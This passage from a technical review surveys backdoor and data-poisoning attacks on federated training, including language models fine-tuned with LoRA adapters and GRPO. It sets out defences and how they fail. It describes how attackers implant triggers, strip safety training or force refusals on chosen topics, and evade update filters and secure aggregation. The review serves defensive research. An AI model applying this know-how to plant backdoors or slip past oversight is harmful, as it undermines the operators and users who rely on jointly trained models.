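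Backdoors with a common opening or an unusual last word faded sooner. One that completed "like driving" with "Jeep" had both weaknesses but still lasted more than 20 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that honest participants often type common openings with other endings, and so overwrite the backdoor. Backdoors that use rare phrases also last longer because of the model's structure. About 94% of its weights belong to individual words, and a participant changes only the weights of words in its own text. If few people write "Astoria", few honest updates change the weights for that word.

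The choice of words also affects how large the malicious update has to be. Bagdasaryan and colleagues changed one word at a time and measured the size of the update needed for high backdoor accuracy:

| Last word of the opening (uses in the Reddit data) | Word to suggest (uses) | Size of update |
|---|---|---|
| is (8.6 million) | palatable (1,000) | 89.5 |
| is (8.6 million) | delicious (11,000) | 53.3 |
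| is (8.6 million) | amazing (1.1 million) | 37.3 |
| looks (250,000) | delicious (11,000) | 45.7 |
| tastes (11,000) | delicious (11,000) | 26.7 |

A rare opening and a common ending both make the update smaller, and a smaller update is more likely to stay within a size limit. But rarity may not explain the whole effect. "Delicious" naturally follows "tastes", so the model had less to learn.

### Pictures labelled with words

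Khan and colleagues attack prompts for the public model CLIP. The trigger is faint noise in a picture, and the false label is a class name. Participants train only the prompt, which consists of four lists of numbers. The poisoned pictures therefore cannot change how CLIP processes images, and the backdoor has to fit into the prompt.

These were the results on five datasets when a quarter of the participants were malicious. FLAME is an earlier defence that groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise.

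| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Attack success, no defence | With FLAME | With SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft types | 32.3% | 93.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Textures | 65.2% | 34.8% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Flowers | 80.9% | 41.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Food | 90.7% | 20.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 94.5% | 16.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

The attack tended to work better where the model was already less accurate, presumably because less noise can push an uncertain model towards another name. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most three percentage points. Some of the success probably comes from the optimised noise alone, but the results do not separate the effect of the noise from that of poisoning.

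SABRE-FL, the defence that Khan and colleagues propose, uses how the noise shifts a picture's features. They trained a small detector on CLIP's features for clean and noisy pictures from an unrelated dataset. Each participant sends the server the features of its training pictures, and the server leaves out the participants whose features are most suspicious. The server must know roughly how many participants are malicious, and participants must reveal something about their pictures. A malicious participant that controls its own software could send the features of clean pictures instead.

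The defence can also fail when data are very uneven. On the aircraft pictures, it cut the attack's success rate from 86.7% to 0.1% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. At 0.1, the rate was 81.3% without the defence and 89.6% with it.

### Triggers made of words

Khan and colleagues could optimise their trigger because pixels, unlike words, can be changed slightly. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. An attacker can calculate in which direction to change those numbers, but the result usually does not correspond to any word. The attacker can use that direction to shortlist replacement words, but then has to test them. The studies of jointly trained language models described below mostly use trigger words or phrases chosen in advance.

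This also makes defence harder. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* that an existing defence recovers triggers by adjusting an image's pixels, a method that has no equivalent in text.

Results are easier to interpret for fixed text triggers than for optimised image triggers. In one experiment, a model trained without an attacker refused about 5% of requests containing the trigger word, while the worst-affected honest participant's model refused up to 78% after an attack. Nearly all of the difference must come from poisoning.

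### Small add-ons to a large model

Participants rarely retrain a whole language model. Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large table of weights, W₀, and adds the product of two thin tables:

W = W₀ + s × B × A

Participants train and send only B and A, which together are called an adapter. The scaling number s is fixed. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million weights. If B has four columns and A has four rows, the adapter has 32,768 weights, or 0.2% as many.

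*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data alone can reliably implant a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, even though the adapter has so few weights. This result is for ordinary training by a single party, not collaborative training.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, tested joint training with ten participants, up to four of them malicious, who all took part in each of 20 rounds. They adapted five existing backdoor attacks to this setting and gave them four different goals. The table shows averages over the five attacks on Llama 2, an open model with about seven billion weights, under plain averaging:

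| Attacker's goal | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | 1.0% | 68.1% | 67.1 points |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.4% | 61.3% | 60.9 points |
| Wrong judgement of a film review | 45.3% | 71.6% | 26.2 points |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 44.0% | 47.2% | 3.2 points |

The first two rows show clear backdoors. In the last row, the trigger made almost no difference, so the attack mostly weakened the model's safety training overall. Chen and colleagues explain that the attack's goal is a general willingness to comply, which the model can learn without tying it to a particular phrase.

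Their defence, FedGraph, looks for participants whose updates are too similar, because malicious participants share a goal while honest ones have different data. The server links any two participants whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each participant by its position in the resulting network, and excludes the outliers. For attacks on tone, it caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones, while FLAME caught 15.9% and excluded 49.5%. This signal would be missing if there were only one attacker, since no other participant would share its goal.

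The evidence that FedGraph preserves the quality of the model's writing is weak. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Perplexity was 353 with FedGraph and 255,749 with plain averaging. The second figure is larger than the vocabulary of any model they tested, so random guessing would have scored better. Either plain averaging had ruined the model or the measurement was faulty.

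### Losing safety training without a trigger

Ye and colleagues designed an attack without a trigger. Their malicious participants trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied, while honest participants trained on ordinary requests or refusals of harmful ones. The attack changes how the model treats a whole category of requests, which makes it more like label flipping than a backdoor. It reduced the model's safety score by as much as 70%, and six existing defences improved safety by at most 4 percentage points.

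Ye and colleagues argue that the defences failed because the malicious updates looked normal, since honest participants also teach the model to answer directly and in detail, only to different requests. The researchers therefore leave the updates alone and repair the finished model. The server generates examples of safe and helpful answers and briefly trains the model on them, which raised safety by up to 69 points.

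*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in Llama 3.1, a later open model. On one combination of datasets, a judging model rated 75.8% of Llama's answers to harmful requests as safe when all participants were honest. The figure was 20.8% with 20% malicious participants and 7.7% with 50%. A simpler test that searches for set phrases gave 60.8% and 45.8%, so the apparent damage depends heavily on the test. Helpfulness scores did not fall, so an operator who checked only those would have missed the attack.

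With 30% malicious participants, the best of seven existing defences raised the judge's figure from 14.8% to 20.6%. Tao and colleagues reached 77.1% with a simple classifier trained beforehand on examples of honest and malicious adapter updates. In this version of the defence, each participant trains a second adapter used only for the check. A participant that can change only its data has to reveal itself in the second adapter, but one that controls its software could pass the check by training that adapter on clean examples.

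An attacker can also misuse safety training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious participants teach the shared model to refuse requests about one chosen topic. The topic works as a semantic trigger, like the green cars, and refusals are already a normal part of the training data. The attack did not reduce the model's general helpfulness or safety, except for a slight decline when 20% of participants were malicious.

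### Honest participants with poisoned text

People collect text from public sources more readily than they label their own photos, so an attacker may be able to poison the training data without controlling a participant. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) assumes that every participant is honest but that some have unknowingly collected poisoned examples. Attack success rates were between 92.8% and 99.5% with 10% of the data poisoned across ten participants, and still above 70% with only 2% poisoned.

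The number of participants with poisoned data mattered as much as the amount of poisoned data. At a poison rate of 10%, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when one participant in ten had poisoned data, and just over 60% of the time when four in ten did. If the 10% refers to each affected participant's own data, 4% of all the data was poisoned in the second case, yet the attack succeeded less often than with 2% spread across all participants.

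Two defences that filter updates, Krum and FreqFed, kept the attack's success rate near zero while fewer than half of the participants were affected. Both failed once most participants were affected, because they treat the majority as normal.

Cleaning the data on each device avoids this problem. *ProtegoFed* (2026) has participants share information to identify poisoned examples, which helps those whose data are mostly poisoned. *FedDetox* (2026) cleans data for preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Both address unintended poisoning, but a malicious participant could skip the cleaning.

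### Passing a backdoor between neighbours

Organisations can also train a language model together without a server. In experiments by Biswas and colleagues, 16 participants each exchanged adapters with three neighbours and averaged what they received. One participant trained its adapter to refuse requests that contained a trigger word. Honest neighbours absorbed part of the backdoor and passed it on. In one experiment, refusals changed little for about twelve rounds and then rose sharply. Across two models and two datasets, the attack's success rate among the attacker's direct neighbours averaged 48% to 63%.

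No participant sees enough adapters to tell which are unusual, so Biswas and colleagues have each recipient test how an adapter behaves. Their defence, CHORUS, puts an example of a refusal in the model's prompt. A backdoored model copies the refusal more readily than a clean one, even when the example uses a different trigger word from the attacker's. All recipients of an adapter then vote on whether to reject it.

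A second test looks for a memorised refusal. The recipient collects phrases that the suspect model tends to produce and measures how much more likely each becomes after an example in the prompt:

r = (rise in the received model) / (rise in the recipient's own model)

The rise is in the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the example raises this average by 2.0 in the recipient's model but by 0.1 in the received one. The ratio is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05, which suggests that the received model had already memorized the phrase. For an unfamiliar phrase, the ratio would be close to 1.

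Together the tests caught every malicious adapter and cut the neighbours' average success rate to at most 2.2%, while rejecting no more than 4.7% of honest adapters. Training took three to four times as long. The tests check for refusals, so a backdoor that changed the tone of answers might well pass them.

### Correct answers with something added

Reinforcement learning can remove the label. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for teaching language models to reason, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores them, for example by checking the final number. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that as long as one trusted party runs this training, an attacker has no preference labels to poison.

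Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied what happens when untrusted participants write some of the answers. These participants exchange text instead of model updates, and each trains its own model on everybody's answers. GRPO gives answer i an advantage, Aᵢ, based on its score rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose honest participants write nine answers, three of them correct, and a malicious one writes three, all correct. With a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both μ and σ are 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1. Training makes every word in those answers more likely, including anything that the attacker has slipped into the reasoning. Half of the rewarded answers contain it, although every final answer among them is correct.

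With one malicious participant out of four, honest models inserted an irrelevant phrase into nearly 100% of their answers within about 40 training steps. In other experiments, they gave a false sum about 90% of the time, added an unnecessary outside software library to more than half of their programs, or more than doubled the length of their answers. Only the false sum resembles a backdoor, because it appears when a problem calls for that calculation, whereas the phrase has no trigger and appears in nearly every answer.

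Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. One rejects an answer if any of its tokens is not among the 50 that the recipient's own model ranks as most likely at that point. This stopped the phrase and the software library, but not the false sum, because the wrong digit was still among the 50. This defence also works only if all participants have the same model.

The other defence uses a separate language model to judge each answer. It stopped the same two attacks, and honest models eventually unlearned the false sum. In a separate test, the judge let through fewer than 4% of the answers with an irrelevant phrase or a false sum, but it rejected a quarter of good honest answers. A larger judge accepted 96% of the honest answers but let through 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge.

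Neither defence stopped the attack that made answers longer. The attack's answers came from the model itself and were correct, so their length was the only reason to reject them. Blagoev and colleagues suggest setting a length limit for each task.

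## What the server can see, and which defences work

Participants who exchange written answers can read each one before training on it. In ordinary federated learning, the server instead receives updates, which are lists of millions of numbers. It can compare the updates with one another, examine the model they produce, test how that model behaves, or ask participants to check their own data. These defences rely on different evidence, so an attack that gets past one may fail against another.

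### Comparing updates with one another

Krum keeps only the update that lies closest to its neighbours. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed it for training spread over many computers, some of which might misbehave. (They named it after a Bulgarian ruler who fought the Byzantine empire.) Suppose the server receives n updates and expects at most f malicious ones. It gives each update a score:

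s(i) = Σ ‖Uᵢ − Uⱼ‖²

The sum includes only the n − f − 2 updates closest to Uᵢ, so a few extreme updates don't distort the scores. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the others.

For example, suppose five participants send updates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.30 for one weight. The 0.30 is malicious, and the 0.10 comes from an honest hospital with unusual patients. With f = 1, Krum scores each update against its two nearest neighbours. It chooses 0.02, which scores 0.0002, while the malicious update scores 0.1129. But if the attacker finds a better trigger that needs an update of only 0.025, that update gets the lowest score, 0.00005. The server then adopts the malicious update alone, whereas in a plain average it would have counted for only a fifth.

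Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f the number of attackers. It also assumes that honest updates are random draws from the same distribution, and that they vary little compared with the length of the true gradient, which they equal on average. With ten participants, one of them an attacker, the gradient must be at least 4.8 times as long as an honest update's typical distance from it. Uneven data break the assumption of a shared distribution, and the limit on variation becomes harder to meet late in training, when the gradient shrinks.

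Even when these conditions hold, the proof shows only that the chosen update points, on average, in a useful direction for the main task, so the update can still carry a backdoor.

The server also has to guess f, the number of malicious participants. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum with an estimate in place of the true number. If the estimate is too low, malicious updates can improve one another's scores. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several low-scoring updates, has the same problem, and it also rejects honest participants if the estimate is too high.

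### Size limits, signs and trusted data

Limiting the size of updates, with or without added noise, relies on a backdoor needing a larger or more precise change than honest training does. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested these defences on text. On tweets, a size limit reduced backdoor accuracy to about 43%, and adding noise reduced it to about 35%. On Reddit comments, a size limit left three backdoors with accuracies of about 62%, 60% and 70%. When participants added stronger noise to their own updates, these fell to 45%, 43% and 55%.

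With the robust learning rate (RLR), the server counts how many updates raise each weight and how many lower it, regardless of their size. If the difference between the two counts reaches a threshold, the server moves the weight as usual. Otherwise, it moves the weight in the opposite direction from the average. Suppose the threshold is four, and the honest participants have no common reason to change a weight that the backdoor needs. Five raise it slightly, four lower it slightly, and the attacker raises it a lot. The average is an increase, but the counts differ by only two, so the server lowers the weight. A larger malicious update would make the server lower it further.

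RLR assumes that honest participants agree about useful changes. When their data are uneven, they may disagree about which way to move a weight that matters for the main task, and the server then moves it the wrong way.

FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data, U₀. The trust score is the cosine similarity between the two, with negative values counted as zero:

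tᵢ = max(0, cos(Uᵢ, U₀))

The server rescales every update to the size of U₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score. The method therefore depends on the server's clean data resembling the participants' data. If the server has no scans of a rare disease, it may give little or no weight to the update from the one hospital that treats it. Dao and colleagues left FLTrust out of their main comparison because they assume the server has no clean data. They consider it contrary to the purpose of federated learning for the server to hold such data.

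### How the update defences performed

Dao and colleagues tested many of these defences on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark described earlier, with ten of 100 participants malicious, random selection and a 300-round attack. Before the attack began, the model trained for 300 rounds with the defence switched on. These are the average success rates over the attack's last 30 rounds, with main-task accuracy from training without an attack:

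| Defence | Fixed trigger | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Size limit | 48.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% | 68.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% | 72.5% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 27.9% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% | 72.6% |
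| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100% | 61.3% |

The accuracy figures, and the false-alarm rates discussed below, appear in the paper's appendix section on FEMNIST, so they may not be for CIFAR-10, although the undefended CIFAR-10 model had a similar accuracy, 74.0%, before the attack.

Krum did best against the fixed trigger and reduced A3FL's success rate by about two thirds. It did much worse when all the malicious participants joined the same round and enlarged their updates. The fixed trigger then succeeded 75.8% of the time, because the malicious updates were close to one another. Limiting the size of updates stopped that attack completely, although it had barely weakened the slower attack.

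FLAME made the fixed trigger more successful than it was with no defence. It rejected only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and about 96% of the updates it rejected were honest. Removing so many honest updates gave the remaining malicious ones more weight.

Multi-Krum's results are flattering because Dao and colleagues supplied it with the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. In rounds without an attacker that number was zero, so Multi-Krum rejected nothing and raised no false alarms. Dao and colleagues also write that Multi-Krum held attacks with rare inputs below 20%, but their table gives 35.4%.

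Under RLR, the attack's success rate varied widely. With the fixed trigger, it averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds but had reached 100% at some point, and the backdoor's recorded lifespan was 97 rounds after the attack. A model trained with RLR from the start would also be of little use, because its accuracy was only 27.9%.

BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless test task in the global model and checks how well each returned model still performs it, because a new backdoor tends to preserve the task and honest training tends to erase it. It held A3FL to 17.2%, although Dao and colleagues write that optimised triggers defeated every detector. However, it achieved this by rejecting almost every update. In rounds with no malicious participants, it flagged 99.1% of updates. In the A3FL test, 12.9% of the updates it flagged were malicious, compared with about 15% if it had flagged every update.

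BackdoorIndicator also flagged 99.3% of IBA's malicious updates, yet IBA still succeeded 100% of the time. IBA's trigger was most likely working as an adversarial perturbation, which no update filter can stop. Testing the trigger on a matched unpoisoned model would settle this, but the benchmark does not include that test.

Lian and colleagues tested a weaker attack, with four malicious participants out of 100 and a fixed trigger. It succeeded 87.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 without a defence. Multi-Krum reduced this to 9.4%, FLTrust to 20.6% and FLAME to 27.7%, while limiting the size of updates and adding noise left it at 71.5%. They ran Multi-Krum with a fixed estimate of two malicious updates per round instead of the true number. FLTrust still gave some weight to 63.5% of the malicious updates, even though it had 100 clean pictures.

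*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences against attacks that included optimised triggers. Training had no server, and each of the 20 participants, three of them malicious, exchanged models with ten neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of IBA, an optimised-trigger attack, exceeded 67.7% under every defence. This is a strict test because the rate is for the worst-affected honest participant instead of the average.

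### What secure aggregation hides

All the defences in the table require the server to see individual updates, and Dao and colleagues assume that it can. Secure aggregation is designed to hide them. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose participants A, B and C have updates of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30 for one weight. A and B share the secret number 7, B and C share 4, and A and C share 2. They send:

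- A: 0.02 + 7 + 2 = 9.02
- B: 0.03 − 7 + 4 = −2.97
- C: 0.30 − 4 − 2 = −5.70

The secret numbers cancel in the sum, which is 0.35. The server can compute the average but cannot tell that C's update was ten times as large as B's. It therefore cannot measure the distances between updates that Krum uses, the sizes it would need to enforce a limit, or the directions that FLTrust compares. BackdoorIndicator also has no individual models to test.

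Giving up secure aggregation would restore this evidence but reduce participants' privacy. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list training data leaking through model updates among the main threats to federated learning. In the word-prediction model described earlier, participants mostly change the weights of words in their own text, so an individual update could show the operator, or anyone who broke into the server, which words someone typed.

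Some defences can still work without giving up all privacy. The range proofs mentioned earlier would let the server enforce size limits again, but not make the other comparisons. Protected hardware could compare updates without showing them to the operator, but everyone would have to trust the hardware.

Individual updates are also weaker evidence when attackers cooperate. If a backdoor needs a total change of 0.30, ten attackers can send 0.03 each. Lian and colleagues describe such attacks, which shrink or rotate the individual updates while preserving their sum. They note that defences that examine the combined model are less exposed.

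### Reconstructing the trigger from the finished model

The server always has the global model, even with secure aggregation. Neural Cleanse searches this model for a trigger. For each class c, it looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, that minimise:

Σ ℓ(G; (1 − m) · x + m · p, c) + λ‖m‖

The first term rewards a pattern that makes the model classify clean pictures as class c. The second penalises a large mask. If most classes need a change to about 200 pixels but "bird" needs only 20, the server can flag "bird" as the probable target of a backdoor. It can then add the reconstructed trigger to clean pictures, give them their correct labels and train the model on them so that the pattern no longer changes its predictions.

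Neural Cleanse needs some clean pictures and assumes that one small pattern works on many of them. IBA and FTA violate this assumption by spreading a different faint trigger over each picture. Neural Cleanse can also raise a false alarm when the natural features of a class yield a pattern as small as a backdoor trigger.

Lian and colleagues used Neural Cleanse with 100 clean pictures to repair CIFAR-10 models with fixed-trigger backdoors. This reduced the backdoors' success rates to between 12% and 58%, but main-task accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points. Further training on clean pictures did not remove the backdoors, and neither did fine-pruning, which deletes units that clean pictures rarely activate.

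The layout of the trigger made a large difference. When each attacker had trained on one of the four pieces, each in a corner of the picture, the full trigger still worked 58.4% of the time after the repair. When every attacker had trained on all four corner pieces, it worked 35.4% of the time. The split backdoor's lead grew from 7.1 percentage points before the repair to 23 after it, and it was ahead with every random seed. No model still responded to a single piece after losing the full trigger, so the repair had not simply missed one of the pieces.

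### Checks by the participants

*SCRUB-FL* collects evidence from the participants' data during training and uses it to repair the finished model. It works as follows:

1. Each participant's software looks for suspicious examples. It flags those whose internal features are extreme along the main direction of variation in their class. It also divides each class into two groups by their features and flags the smaller group.
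2. The software trains a small generator to imitate the flagged examples and sends its weights to the server, which averages the generators.
3. After training, the server generates 1,000 suspicious pictures. It trains the model to give every class the same probability on these pictures, while still classifying 500 clean pictures correctly.

The defence does not require the server to know the trigger or its target. In tests where 20% to 40% of participants were malicious, it reduced the attack's average success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.4% to 4.0%, while main-task accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.9%. On traffic signs, it reduced the success rate from 99.1% to 3.9%, while accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.2%. Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate on traffic signs to 8.6%, but accuracy dropped to 37.3%.

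These are the best repair results here, but they depend on the attacker running the checks and training the generator as instructed, even if it poisons the data. A participant that controls its own software could send a generator trained on clean pictures. The method is therefore better suited to data-only attacks or to protected hardware.

The 500 clean pictures also came from the test set, so the accuracy figures are somewhat too high if they include those pictures. The experiments used only fixed patches, so they do not show whether the generator could learn IBA's faint triggers or whether unlearning would remove them.

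A different approach lets each honest participant protect its own copy of the model. In Molina-Coronado (2024), *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, participants search for possible triggers throughout training. For each class in its data, a participant looks for a small pattern that makes the model classify pictures of that class as another. After the last round, it adds these patterns to its clean pictures, keeps the correct labels and trains its copy on the altered pictures to resist the patterns.

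This defence works with secure aggregation and does not require malicious participants to cooperate. On handwritten digits with uneven data, it reduced the success rate of an attack with enlarged updates from 99.1% to 6.4%, while main-task accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.4%. The tests covered only fixed triggers on small greyscale images. Also, a participant with no images of cars cannot search for a trigger that turns cars into birds.

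### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences come with a proof that an attack within stated limits cannot change a prediction. One method, smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the model's weights and takes a majority vote of the copies' predictions. CRFL (2021) applies smoothing to federated learning and also limits the size of the global model's weights.

In the basic version of smoothing, the vote cannot change if an attack moves the weights by less than:

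R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

σ is the amount of noise on each weight, and p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the two leading classes. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.01 and the classes receive 90% and 10% of the votes, R is about 0.013. In a network with 2.7 million weights, the noise itself has a typical total size of about 16, more than 1,000 times as large. More noise would increase the protected distance if the votes stayed the same, but it also makes the copies less accurate, so the leading class may lose votes.

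Differential privacy also limits what malicious participants can do. In its simplest form, one participant can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose a marked car would have a 1% chance of being classified as a "bird" without the attack. With ε = 1, one malicious participant could raise this to at most 2.7%. For five, the limit would be a factor of 148, so the guarantee would no longer exclude any outcome. Sun and colleagues call their noise "weak" differential privacy because they added enough to stop their attack but too little to give meaningful privacy.

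Both guarantees compare the attacked model with the model that honest training would have produced. If an optimised trigger already causes the honestly trained model to classify an image as a bird, a certificate that the attack did not change this prediction offers no protection against the trigger.

### Honest participants who look suspicious

Update filters cannot easily distinguish a malicious participant from an honest one with unusual data. In rounds without an attacker, FLAME flagged 39.3% of honest updates and DeepSight, another filter, flagged 25.6%. GShield, a defence by Sameera and colleagues, excludes some honest participants by design. It learns what normal updates look like during opening rounds assumed to be free of attackers, then rejects both malicious and "low-quality" updates that do not fit.

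The problem is clearest on FEMNIST, where each participant is a different writer. About 10% of the participants were malicious, so if the server had rejected updates at random, about 10% of the rejected updates would have been malicious. With Multi-Krum, only 2.1% were malicious when the attack used rare inputs, and 0.2% when it used IBA. Multi-Krum did worse than random rejection, even though the server knew exactly how many updates to reject, because the malicious updates looked more typical than those of many honest writers.

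Molina-Coronado's results also show how much uneven data can matter. On handwritten digits, FLAME and a defence called LFighter reduced the success rate of enlarged updates to 0% when the data was even, but the rate was 99.1% under both when it was uneven. But the test with uneven data had 20 participants instead of 100, so uneven data may not explain the whole difference.

Average accuracy can hide the harm to excluded participants. FLAME's accuracy was only 2.2 points below plain averaging's. But if a hospital's patients make up 2% of the test cases, and accuracy for them falls from 90% to 40% because the server keeps rejecting the hospital's updates, overall accuracy falls by just one point. Bouchiha and colleagues report the lowest accuracy of any honest participant's model alongside the average, but they test the models on general test data. To detect this harm, an operator would also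 need to measure accuracy on each participant's own kind of data.
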